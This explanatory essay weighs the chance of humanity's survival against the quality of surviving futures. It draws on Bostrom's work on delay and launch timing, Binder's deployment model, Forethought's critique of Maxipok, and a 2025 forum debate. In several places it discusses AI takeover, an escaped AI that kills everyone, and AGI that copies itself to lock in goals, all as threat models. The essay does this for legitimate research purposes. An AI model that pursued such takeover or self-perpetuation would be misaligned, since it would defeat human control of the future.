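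The split matters more for policies that trade one kind of failure for the other. Suppose engineers add a device that makes an escaped AI shut itself down after it has killed everyone, which moves ten percentage points of probability from takeover to total extinction. The device lowers expected value by 0.0085 with the first pair of values and raises it by 0.012 with the second. Someone who used a single *r* for both outcomes would conclude that the device made no difference.

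Averaging over surviving futures can mislead us in a similar way. MacAskill and Trammell imagine that the world is equally likely to be well run, with Flourishing at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with Flourishing at 1% and a 38% risk. The average Flourishing over the two is 10%. But if somebody has just prevented a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that the world is a badly run one, because that is where most catastrophes happen. The expected value of the future that person has saved is

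0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.19 = 0.019,

about a fifth of the average. So each point of survival probability gained this way is worth about a fifth of what we would have thought. By the same reasoning, we should be readier to give up survival probability if the extra failures would happen mainly in badly run worlds.

The worlds most in danger may also be the ones where survival is worth the most. If computers can in principle do far more with each calculation than they do now, AI might become dangerous more suddenly, but a civilization that survived could also create far more value from the same machines. MacAskill and Trammell think this effect is probably weaker than the other one, but accept that this is debatable.

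### Improving a future we probably won't reach

A 1% chance of human survival doesn't by itself make it pointless to improve the future that survivors would have. If *r* is zero, making survival certain would multiply the expected value by 100, but a project that made surviving futures 200 times better would multiply it by 200. The formula supports this reasoning up to a point, since doubling *v* is worth half our chance of survival whether that chance is 80% or 1%.

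If *v* is already 0.1, it can rise at most tenfold, even in the best feasible future. At a 1% chance of survival, making every surviving future perfect would add 0.009, while making survival certain would add 0.099. The first change would add more only if *v* were below 0.01, which is much more pessimistic than MacAskill's figure.

When survival is unlikely, it is also harder to know what would improve the future. If humanity survives against odds of a hundred to one, something unusual has probably happened. Perhaps governments cooperated far better than expected, or a war destroyed the factories that make computer chips. Giving governments more power over AI companies might improve the future in the first case and ruin it in the second. Ten years spent drafting legal rights for digital minds may also be wasted if the courts meant to enforce them no longer exist.

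A 2026 model in Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* also implies that when several factors multiply together, people working on one should act as if they are optimistic about the others. Suppose the chance of survival is equally likely to be 90% or 10%. Raising *v* by 0.1 adds 0.09 in the first case and 0.01 in the second, so nine-tenths of the expected benefit comes from worlds where survival was likely. People who work on *v* should therefore choose projects that suit those worlds. Forethought also considers the possibility that flourishing is nearly certain or nearly hopeless whatever anyone does, which makes work on flourishing look about half as promising.

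Pessimists about survival who want to improve the quality of the future may do better to work on raising *r* than *v*. At a 1% chance of survival, raising *r* by 0.001 adds as much expected value as raising *v* by 0.099, because failure is 99 times as likely as survival. They could try, for instance, to make an AI more likely to care about conscious minds even if it ignores its makers' other wishes. MacAskill and Trammell think that some people should be trying to improve futures in which humans lose control, and that almost nobody is interested in doing so.

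### Paying for safety with time

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called on AI developers to coordinate a slowdown. Slowing down reverses the trade considered so far, because it gives up some of the future's value to make survival more likely.

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) calculated how many potential lives such delays would lose. He took the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, to contain about ten trillion stars. If ten billion people could live around each star, more than ten trillion potential lives would be lost for every second that settlement was delayed. If the stars' energy were instead used to run human minds on computers, the loss would be about 10<sup>29</sup> lives a second. The term "astronomical waste" properly means the loss from delay, as the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Astronomical waste*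 points out, though writers often use it for what we would lose through extinction.

Bostrom concluded that safety matters more than speed, even though these figures seem to make speed the most urgent concern. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes only a tiny share of what we could ever have, whereas extinction wastes all of it. By his estimate, reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

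For example, suppose that *p* is 0.80, *r* is zero, and a surviving civilization would create value at a steady rate for a billion years. Raising *p* to 0.81 would then make up for losing 1/81 of the future's value, or about 12 million years' worth.

The answer also depends on *r*. If failure would leave a civilization half as good as ours, the extra percentage point of survival probability is worth half as much, about 6 million years of delay. If the replacement would be 99% as good, the point is still worth over 100,000 years, but if it would be equally good, no delay is worthwhile. Bostrom's conclusion therefore holds for almost anyone who thinks a human future would be better than what replaced it.

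On these assumptions, a total utilitarian facing a 20% risk from AI should keep waiting as long as another year would reduce the risk by more than about 0.00000008 percentage points. In practice, waiting is also risky, because a nuclear war or an engineered virus might end civilization in the meantime, and a well-designed AI might have prevented it.

Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs these background risks against the single large risk of launching a powerful AI. The best time to launch is when another year of safety work would raise the chance of a successful launch by no more than a year of background risk would lower it. If other dangers carry a 0.1% risk a year, and an AI launched today has an 80% chance of being safe, waiting a year lowers the chance of success by 0.08 percentage points. The delay is justified only if safety work raises it by at least that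 much.

Binder was surprised by how easily a gamble with a risk of a few per cent could be rational for humanity. People who care mainly about their own survival should take even bigger gambles, so spreading safety techniques may not always make the world safer. An ageing dictator who would never launch an AI with a 60% chance of killing everyone might launch one once a new technique cut the risk to 30%.

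Greenblatt and Barnett discussed such a threshold in their exchange about the value of unaligned AI. Greenblatt would go ahead once a further year of delay reduced the risk of catastrophe by only 0.01 to 0.1 percentage points. Barnett at first thought Greenblatt wanted the risk itself to be that low. He found the figure more reasonable when he understood that it was the reduction per year, but he would still go ahead while each year of delay was reducing the risk by more than that.

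The low end of Greenblatt's range is more than 100,000 times the total utilitarian's figure, so his range makes sense only if delay does some harm besides leaving stars unused. Background risk would be enough to explain it, since the 0.08 points it implies fall within his range. Barnett cares a great deal about people alive now, and delay harms them much more.

### Why people now alive should wait less

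Each year of delay takes away one-billionth of a billion-year civilization's future. But if people alive today have 40 years left on average, about one in forty of them will die during that year and won't benefit from anything that comes later. Bostrom noted in 2003 that someone who cares mainly about existing people must therefore balance the risk of a catastrophe against the risk that those people die of old age.

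Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out this balance in detail. He supposes that a safe superintelligence would produce medicine that keeps everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. In the simplest version, humanity must either launch the AI at once or never launch it, and a failed launch kills everyone. If *x* is the chance of failure, launching raises life expectancy when

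(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%.

The exchange-rate formula gives the same answer. Measured in years of life, *v* is 40 without the AI and *d* is 1,360. The 40 years are an average, treated here as certain, so *p* is 1. *r* is zero because these people will be dead if the launch fails. The limit is therefore 1,360 / 1,400, or about 97%. If the AI's medicine added only 20 years, the limit would be 20 / 60, or about 33%. The value of aliens or a later species does not affect *r* for these people, because nobody alive today would be there to benefit.

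If people can also choose when to launch, they should wait only while safety improves fast enough. Suppose the risk today is 20%. Waiting a year makes one person in forty miss an 80% chance of a very long life, which is as bad as adding two percentage points of risk. The year of ordinary life they get while waiting offsets slightly less than a tenth of a point. So waiting is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk by more than about 1.9 points a year.

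| What counts | Smallest yearly fall in AI risk that justifies waiting |
|---|---|
| All future lives, with no other dangers | 0.00000008 points |
| All future lives, with a 0.1% risk a year from other causes | 0.08 points |
| Only people now alive | 1.9 points |

Two people could therefore agree on how dangerous AI is and how fast safety research is reducing the danger, and still disagree about a slowdown. If the risk were 20% and each year of delay cut it by half a percentage point, someone counting all future lives would wait, while someone counting only people alive today would launch.

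Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually a few years at most, unless AI is very dangerous at first. His formula gives these results for an AI with a 50% chance of killing everyone if launched today:

| Yearly reduction in the remaining risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | About 9 years | 19% |
| 50% | About 4 years | 3% |

When safety improves by only 1% a year, waiting the first year reduces the risk by half a point but loses 1.2 points to deaths from other causes. When safety improves very fast, a short wait is enough, so the longest waits come at intermediate rates.

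The best launch date also depends on other assumptions. People who care less about the distant future should want a later launch, since they have less to gain from living for centuries. If ordinary medicine slowed ageing, fewer people would die during the wait, which also favours a later launch. People who are old, ill or poor should want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable, because they have less to lose or less time to wait.

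Bostrom thinks the best time for a pause is after engineers have built a capable system but before they put it to full use. They can then test the actual system instead of guessing what it will be like, so each month of the pause brings more safety. He summarises the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", and suggests a final pause of months or a few years. But he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. Companies might move to countries with fewer rules, or the authority that enforces the pause might become totalitarian. In the second case, the pause would make survival more likely but the future worse, like the permanent world authority in the opening example.

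### What the 97% leaves out

Bostrom's risk figures are for the risk of people dying, not of humans losing control. An AI that took over the galaxy but spared everyone on Earth would count as no loss of life, so he says the highest tolerable chance of a misaligned superintelligence might be close to 100%. The figures don't measure how much human control of the long-run future is worth. He deliberately left out future generations, aliens and digital minds, and says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

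Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, nevertheless reads *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as mostly an argument for rushing, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Readers discussing the paper online made more specific objections, including that people now alive want things besides more years for themselves. They want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and some want to live in a world they can understand. An 85-year-old grandmother might gain most from an early launch and still vote against it. Bostrom replied that love for the young is a reason to wait, but love for elderly parents is a reason to launch sooner.

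Another reader pointed out that some failures could be worse than death. The owners of a powerful AI might use it to keep everyone else in permanent servitude, and life-extending medicine could keep miserable people alive for centuries. Such outcomes make *r* negative. If every failure led to a 1,400-year life as bad as the successful one would be good, *r* would be −1,400 and the highest acceptable risk would fall from 97% to 1,360 / 2,800, or about 49%.

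Several readers rejected the approach because a view that ignores future people would permit any gamble with humanity's existence if the odds were good enough for people alive today. Bostrom answered that he wouldn't endorse the view all things considered, but that it might be part of a better view or hold some seats in a moral parliament.

Giving this view even a little weight could shorten the wait considerably. Suppose a person takes a weighted average of this view and the total view, with both scaled so that a successful launch today is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0. If she gives 5% of the weight to people now alive and ignores all other dangers, she should stop waiting when another year would reduce a 20% risk by less than about 0.1 percentage points. That threshold is at the top of Greenblatt's range, and is more than a million times what it would be if she gave the total view all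 the weight.

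## How much surviving futures differ in value, and whether that can be changed

The exchange rate matters only if people can change how good the future is as well as how likely they are to survive. According to *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from Forethought, Bostrom suggested that people who want to do good impartially should, as a rule of thumb, maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. This rule, which he called Maxipok, does not distinguish between better and worse OK outcomes.

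Following Maxipok can make things worse if the futures that avoid catastrophe differ in value. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives an example in which small terrorist groups can build weapons that would kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but it would also make civilization less diverse and more authoritarian forever, reducing the value of the future by 5%. Someone who follows Maxipok must set up the government. But if the free civilization is worth *v* and extinction would leave a universe worth 0, doing so lowers expected value from 0.99*v* to 0.95*v*. The government would be the better choice only if extinction led to an outcome worse than −4*v*.

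### Two peaks or a spread

Bostrom's rule relies on the premise that likely futures fall fairly sharply into very good ones and very bad ones. He wrote that the idea of existential risk is most useful if this is true, and less useful if many equally plausible futures lie in between. The Forethought paper calls this premise Dichotomy. In its strict form, nearly all the probability is on futures whose value is either near zero or near some high value, and nothing we do can produce a future outside those two groups.

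The table shows one distribution with two peaks and one that is spread out. Both include a 20% chance of catastrophe.

| Value of the future | Two peaks | Spread out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.2 | – | 16% |
| 0.4 | – | 16% |
| 0.6 | – | 16% |
| 0.8 | – | 16% |
| 0.95 | 80% | – |
| 1 | – | 16% |

If we avoid catastrophe, the future has an expected value of 0.95 with two peaks and 0.6 with the spread. Suppose a reform would close half the gap between that value and 1. With two peaks, it raises the value from 0.95 to 0.975, which is worth a loss of about two percentage points in the chance of avoiding catastrophe. With the spread, it raises the value from 0.6 to 0.8, which is worth a loss of 20 points.

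Two peaks would not rule out every trade. Maxipok is about avoiding catastrophe, and humans could keep control of civilization and still make it worthless. Suppose humans have an 80% chance of keeping control, but half the futures they control are worth 0 and the other half 0.95. A policy that cut the worthless share to a quarter would be worth giving up almost 27 percentage points of human control. Maxipok would also favor this policy, because it makes an acceptable outcome more likely. So Dichotomy counts against risking catastrophe for a modest improvement, but not against risking human control to avoid a worthless future.

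### Many ways to miss

Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill compare reaching a near-best future to sailing to an uninhabited island. The expedition might succeed because the island is big and close, because the crew navigate well, or because they can send out small boats and not everyone has to land. Similarly, most futures might be near-best if many kinds of society are almost as good as possible, if people come to agree on the right aims, or if the few who have those aims can bargain with everyone else.

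Moorhouse and MacAskill think that few possible futures are close to the best one, partly because the value of a future may be the product of several factors. Suppose a civilization has an even chance of getting each of four questions right, such as how to treat digital minds and what to do with distant stars, and each mistake destroys 80% of the remaining value.

| Mistakes | Probability | Value |
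|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 1 |
| One | 25% | 0.2 |
| Two | 38% | 0.04 |
| Three | 25% | 0.008 |
| Four | 6% | 0.0016 |

The expected value is 0.13, close to MacAskill's illustrative 10%, even though an observer might judge that each society gets about half of what matters right. Guaranteeing the right answer to one question would raise it to 0.22. But if each mistake destroyed 99.9% of the value, the same structure would produce two peaks, with every future worth either 1 or at most 0.001. So to refute Dichotomy, we need to know how much of the value survives each mistake as well as how many mistakes are possible.

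Some uses of matter and energy might be so much better than all others that the rest are almost worthless by comparison. *Beyond Existential Risk* calls whatever produces the most value per unit of resources "valorium". If valorium is more than a thousand times as good as what people would otherwise make, then on a scale where a future full of it is worth 1, nearly every other future is worth almost nothing. This would support Dichotomy, but it would also make Maxipok very demanding, because a galaxy of happy, free people would count as an existential catastrophe if they hadn't made valorium.

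The evidence is mixed on whether valorium is so much better than everything else. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Dostoevsky said something similar about the moments before his epileptic seizures. In one survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. On the other hand, sensations such as brightness and loudness grow much more slowly than the light or sound that causes them, and pleasure may also grow more slowly than its causes.

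People's choices also suggest a smaller gap. Few people would confidently give up ten years as good as the best experiences of their lives for three days of the best experience possible, followed by almost ten years that are neither good nor bad. Yet the three days would be worth more if the best possible experience were more than about 1,200 times as good as their own best moments. We may just be unable to imagine such joy. Evolution made our pain more intense than our joy because an animal can die in minutes, and nothing else that happens in minutes can help it reproduce as much as death prevents it from reproducing. A mind with a different history might feel joy as intense as our worst agony. The Forethought paper leaves the question open, which seems right.

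It does reject the argument that because almost all *possible* arrangements of matter are worthless, almost all *likely* ones are too. Very few ways of arranging steel and rubber make a working car, yet General Motors builds working cars every day.

### When more resources stop helping

The island might be large if value has an upper limit. On a linear view, such as total utilitarianism, a civilization that uses twice as many stars equally well is twice as good. On a bounded view, each further star adds less, and the total never passes some limit. Most civilizations that last might then end up near the limit, which would divide futures into two groups.

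MacAskill defended the appeal of this view in the online discussion *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett 2025). He described a common-sense utopia that never leaves the solar system and ends with the Sun in about five billion years. Civilization could reach roughly 10<sup>22</sup> stars, so on a linear view this utopia has less than one part in 10<sup>22</sup> of the value available. On that view, we should trade the utopia for near-certain extinction and a slightly better than one-in-10<sup>22</sup> chance of filling every star. MacAskill called this the most problematic implication of classical utilitarianism. He was also uneasy about trading the utopia for a 10% chance of a utopia twenty times the size and a 90% chance of extinction.

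A simple formula shows how a bounded view avoids these gambles. Let *W* be total welfare, measured in common-sense utopias, and let the value of the future be *W*/(*W* + 1). One utopia is worth 0.5 and twenty are worth about 0.95. A 10% chance of twenty is worth only 0.095, so we should keep the one we have.

But the limit has to lie in a narrow range. If it is too high, most surviving futures fall far short of it, and if it is too low, our present world is already close to it and the far future can add little. The formula also implies a different choice if *W* includes everyone in the universe. Suppose aliens already enjoy the equivalent of a thousand utopias. One more utopia would add about a millionth to the value of the universe, and twenty more would add almost twenty times as much. The 10% gamble would then be nearly twice as good as the certain utopia. Someone with a bounded view would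 therefore have to find out about aliens before deciding, and might choose as a total utilitarian would.

Suffering is a further difficulty because its badness doesn't seem to have a limit. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests that a solar system full of beings in agony would plausibly be ten times as bad if it were ten times as large. If value has a low upper limit and no lower one, even a minuscule chance that somebody fills every star system with beings in agony outweighs all the good that survivors could do. The bounded view would then support extinction rather than Maxipok. Terrible futures also wouldn't form a second group near zero, because there would be no limit to how bad they could be.

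### Agreement after long reflection

Even if the island is small, people may learn to steer towards it. Bostrom suggested that many sufficiently good civilizations would gradually approach the best possible course. The Forethought paper compares this to a planet's gravity pulling in any object that comes close enough. On this view, a civilization that could achieve 1% of the possible value would almost certainly go on to achieve 90% or more.

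One reason to expect this is that selfish desires are easier to satisfy than moral ones. A second house adds less to a person's comfort than the first, but helping a second stranger does as much good as helping the first. Suppose a woman gets 1,000 × √*x* units of satisfaction from spending *x* dollars on herself, and *y* units from spending *y* dollars on doing good. She gets the most satisfaction by spending $250,000 on herself and the rest on doing good. That is a quarter of her money if she has a million dollars, but only 0.025% if she has a billion. So even people with a weak wish to do good might devote nearly all of an enormous fortune to it.

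This argument assumes that almost everyone who controls resources has at least a weak wish to do good, that none of their selfish wishes keep growing with their wealth, and that their ideas of the good are correct. All three assumptions are doubtful. Someone might want to live as long as possible or to own as many galaxies as possible. If one person wants to be the richest person alive, that wish is easy to satisfy, but if a million people want it, no amount of wealth can satisfy them all. And a religious believer who controls a billion stars might use all of them for temples.

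Reflection would have to correct such mistakes, but people can avoid reflecting. An immortal dictator who suspected that a moral argument would change his mind could avoid hearing it, or he could hear it, accept it and not care. MacAskill notes that people who deny objective moral truths can still worry that the future won't match the preferences they would have after ideal reflection. But if there are no such truths, we have less reason to expect that reflection would lead everyone to the same views.

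### Dividing the stars and trading them

If people never agree, they may divide the universe. Suppose groups that would create flourishing minds control 30% of the stars and the others create nothing of value. If value is linear in resources, this future is 30% as valuable as the best one. A policy that raises those groups' share to 31% does as much good as adding one percentage point to the probability of the best future, but someone who follows Maxipok would ignore it because it doesn't avert a catastrophe.

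Division is a strong objection to Dichotomy because it applies even if everyone who reflects agrees, as long as some groups never reflect. But trade could bring a divided universe much closer to the best one. In Greenblatt's example, status seekers want the prettiest stars and leave most of the rest to altruists. If each side started with half the stars, the status seekers might swap all but a thousandth of theirs for the altruists' share of the prettiest ones. Nearly all the stars would then support flourishing minds, and the future would be worth more than 0.99 instead of 0.5.

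Such a swap is impossible if the other half belongs to collectors who want as many stars as possible. Temple builders are easier to bargain with if the temple walls can hold computers that run happy minds. Suppose such a temple gives each side 90% of what it would get from having the star to itself. Both sides would rather put these temples everywhere and get 90% than divide the stars and get 50%. But if only pure valorium is worth much, a shared design might have a thousandth of valorium's value, and the altruists would do better to keep their own half.

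Trade therefore leads to a near-best future only if some powerful people have the right aims, the others want things that leave room for a deal, and everyone keeps their promises. It also requires protection against threats. Somebody who wants more stars could threaten to create tormented minds unless altruists give up their own stars, and altruists would be easy to threaten because they care about those minds. Moorhouse and MacAskill see no reason to expect people with the right aims to win a contest of force.

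Someone who can't decide between the two distributions should usually plan for a spread of values. If we give each column of the earlier table a 50% chance of being right, each of the middle values still has an 8% chance. This reasoning fails if the best futures would be far better when Dichotomy is true, because Dichotomy would then dominate the average. But giving Dichotomy more weight for this reason would also let even more extreme versions of it dominate, which is the problem of fanaticism again.

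### Whether an improvement would last

Differences in value between surviving futures give us a reason to accept a lower chance of survival only if we can cause lasting changes. Suppose the chance of survival is 0.8, the future is worth 0.5 if we survive and 0 if we don't, and a reform would raise the 0.5 to 0.6. If the reform is permanent, it is worth giving up as much as about 13 percentage points of survival probability. If the future lasts a billion years and the reform fades after 10,000, that falls to 0.00016 percentage points.

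In the symposium, Mogensen worried that most attempts to improve values and institutions would fade in this way, whereas extinction is permanent. If he is right, we should concentrate on making sure that some civilization originating on Earth survives. This priority also differs from Maxipok, because it gives little reason to work on AI alignment, which mostly doesn't prevent total extinction.

*Beyond Existential Risk* describes two ways in which a change made this century could become permanent:

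- *Enforcement by machines.* A government could give the job of upholding a constitution to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work a human can. Human officials die and their successors change their minds, but an AI can copy itself exactly, store backups in many places and compare itself with the original to check that its goals haven't shifted.
- *Settlement of space.* Attackers would have to cross enormous distances, while defenders could surround themselves with clouds of dust or threaten to destroy whatever the attackers wanted. If defence is that much easier than attack, the first groups to settle each star might keep it forever, along with their values.

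Earlier events could matter by affecting who is in charge when these things happen. A dictator who can hold power for only ten years might use that time to secure twenty more, and if somebody develops AGI in those twenty years, his rule might never end. MacAskill compared this influence to billiards, where one ball moves another that the player never touches. A law on the rights of digital minds might last only a few decades but still influence a permanent settlement.

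MacAskill thought that such a lock-in was quite a bit more likely this century than extinction. Mogensen's gut reaction was that extinction was at least as likely, though he said he hadn't thought about it much and that the answer depended on what counts as lock-in. Their disagreement may not matter much, because a reform can be valuable without being certain to last. If the reform in the example has a one-in-ten chance of becoming permanent and otherwise fades, it is worth about 1.6 points of survival. Lock-in would also preserve mistakes, as in the frozen civilization of the opening example, so a high chance of lock-in makes good reforms more valuable but also makes bad ones more dangerous.

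### Whether anyone knows what to do

MacAskill thinks the best argument against prioritizing better futures concerns tractability, meaning how much progress additional work would make. David Manheim (2025), in *but is increasing the value of futures tractable?*, argues that we can do much less to improve surviving futures than to prevent extinction. We know roughly what might kill everyone, and we can at least avoid building it. Nobody has guided a civilization over thousands of years, and a reform that helps in one possible future may do harm in another.

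His last point implies that a reform is worth less even if it lasts. Suppose a permanent reform has a 55% chance of raising the value of the future by 0.1 and a 45% chance of lowering it by 0.1. The expected improvement is only 0.01, which is worth about 1.6 points of survival instead of 13. If the reform also has a 10% chance of lasting, it is worth about 0.16 points.

Nick Laing replied to Manheim with a list of people who set out to improve the future and succeeded, including those who abolished slavery, won votes for women and banned poison gas. He noted that most of them did so by changing laws and customs in their own time. These examples suggest that people can often tell which changes would be improvements. They don't show whether the improvements will last more than a few centuries. Laing wasn't persuaded that people could improve the future except through changes in the present.

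The philosopher Tyler John argued that AI could make lasting influence much easier, because if we build AIs with stable goals that we understand, and nothing else is strong enough to stop them, whoever chooses those goals can predict what will happen to the universe. Derek Shiller argued more generally that better technology should help people design institutions that keep pursuing the same aims. Manheim answered that alignment researchers haven't solved the problem of giving powerful AIs goals we understand, and that most people would count work on it as preventing existential risk. He added that a powerful AI with simple goals would almost guarantee a terrible outcome.

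John's argument shows how someone might make a particular future permanent, but not how they would know which one to choose. Toby Tremlett, who organised the debate week, raised a related objection to shaping the future at all: visions of it that he would have found unobjectionable a century ago would probably seem bad to him now. One answer is to postpone permanent decisions instead of trying to make them well. Governments could ban the settlement of other stars for a fixed period, or write treaties that lapse unless later generations renew them. MacAskill calls the aim of such work "viatopia", a state in which society can guide itself towards a near-best future without knowing in advance what that future looks like. People who disagree about utopia could still agree to keep several options open.

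MacAskill's other reason for optimism is the history of work on AI takeover. He was once very sceptical of it because there was almost nowhere to work or donate, but researchers then developed better plans and founded dozens of organisations. The same might happen with work on better futures. The comparison is imperfect, because nobody can test a treaty's effects a million years from now the way engineers can test whether today's AI follows instructions.

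How easily the future can be changed also depends on who opposes the change. John described efforts to change the long-run future as long-term power grabs by people with particular values, a description he called cynical. Powerful people will oppose anyone who threatens their position now, but few of them care who controls distant galaxies in a thousand years. He therefore thought that changes that shift power only in the far future would face less competition, which would make rules for space easier to influence than, say, who runs a government today.

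### The debate of March 2025

During the *Existential Choices Debate Week*, from 17 to 23 March 2025, users of the Effective Altruism Forum voted on how strongly they agreed or disagreed with the statement "On the margin, it is better to work on reducing the chance of our ...". "On the margin" meant that voters should consider where one more talented person or funder would do the most good. A footnote defined "our" and "we" as intelligent life originating on Earth.

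That footnote caused much of the confusion that MacAskill had expected. In *Discussion Thread* (Tremlett 2025), William Kiely said the footnote completely changed the ordinary meaning of the statement, because an AI could kill every human without causing "our" extinction. He ignored it and voted in fairly strong agreement. Owen Cotton-Barratt followed it and disagreed with the statement, although he thought the risk of an AI catastrophe deserved the most attention. Another user thought he had voted the wrong way round. People with the same priorities could therefore vote on opposite sides.

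Tremlett considered changing the footnote so that a takeover by AI without consciousness or moral value would count as extinction. Cotton-Barratt objected that people would then have to settle what has moral value before they could agree on what the question meant. For example, an AI civilization might be worthless except for some small part, and it would be unclear whether that counted as extinction. He preferred to group MacAskill's four aims into two pairs. The first pair was securing any future for intelligent life from Earth and making human-controlled futures more likely, and the second was improving human-controlled futures and improving AI-controlled ones.

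Estimates of the chance of extinction also depended heavily on how extinction was defined. Moorhouse put the chance of total extinction this century at much less than 1%, since he could hardly imagine an AI catastrophe that left no AI behind. MacAskill gave a 1–5% chance of passing a point of no return, such as a disaster that kills humans and most other mammals, after which no species capable of technology ever evolves again. Mogensen thought an engineered pandemic might be the main danger, because other species seem unlikely to develop a culture like ours. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a moratorium on advanced AI, put the chance of extinction without a moratorium at about 90%. He expected an AI to destroy all life on Earth and didn't think the AI itself would count as life or matter morally.

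If total extinction has a 1% chance and would leave a universe worth 0, preventing it entirely raises the expected value of the future by about 1%. Raising the value of surviving futures from 0.5 to just over 0.505 would do as much good. If the chance of extinction were 5%, the value would have to rise to about 0.526. If it were 90%, preventing extinction would multiply the expected value by ten, which no improvement to a future already worth 0.5 could match. Voters who disagreed about the statement may therefore have disagreed mainly about whether an AI civilization counts as survival.

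Several voters cited tractability, which can be a reason to put survival first even for someone who rejects Dichotomy. One thought improving good futures was probably more important than preventing extinction but much less tractable. Another accepted that moving from 98% to 99% of the possible value is as good as moving from zero to 1%, but thought extinction might be the only thing whose effects we can predict so far ahead.

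Michael St Jules favoured better futures for a different reason. He didn't think it was good to create happy people for their own sake, but he wanted any future people to have good lives. Preventing extinction saves billions of people now alive, whereas improving the future could affect vastly more. MacAskill objected that our actions also change who will exist, so we wouldn't be benefiting particular future people. St Jules agreed that this was mostly true in a strict sense, but said that on some views it is still better for a happier person to exist instead of a less happy one.

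The user jackva doubted that the question was worth debating in public, because few projects predictably serve only survival or only the quality of the future. Another participant in the *Existential Choices Debate Week* thought that work that serves both was the most effective way to improve the future. Careful development of AI, for instance, could reduce the risk of extinction and also make a surviving civilization wiser. But funders still have to favour some projects over others. One commenter in Tremlett's symposium suggested that someone focused on extinction should put more into controlling AIs and watching for asteroids, while someone focused on better futures should put more into the rights of digital minds.
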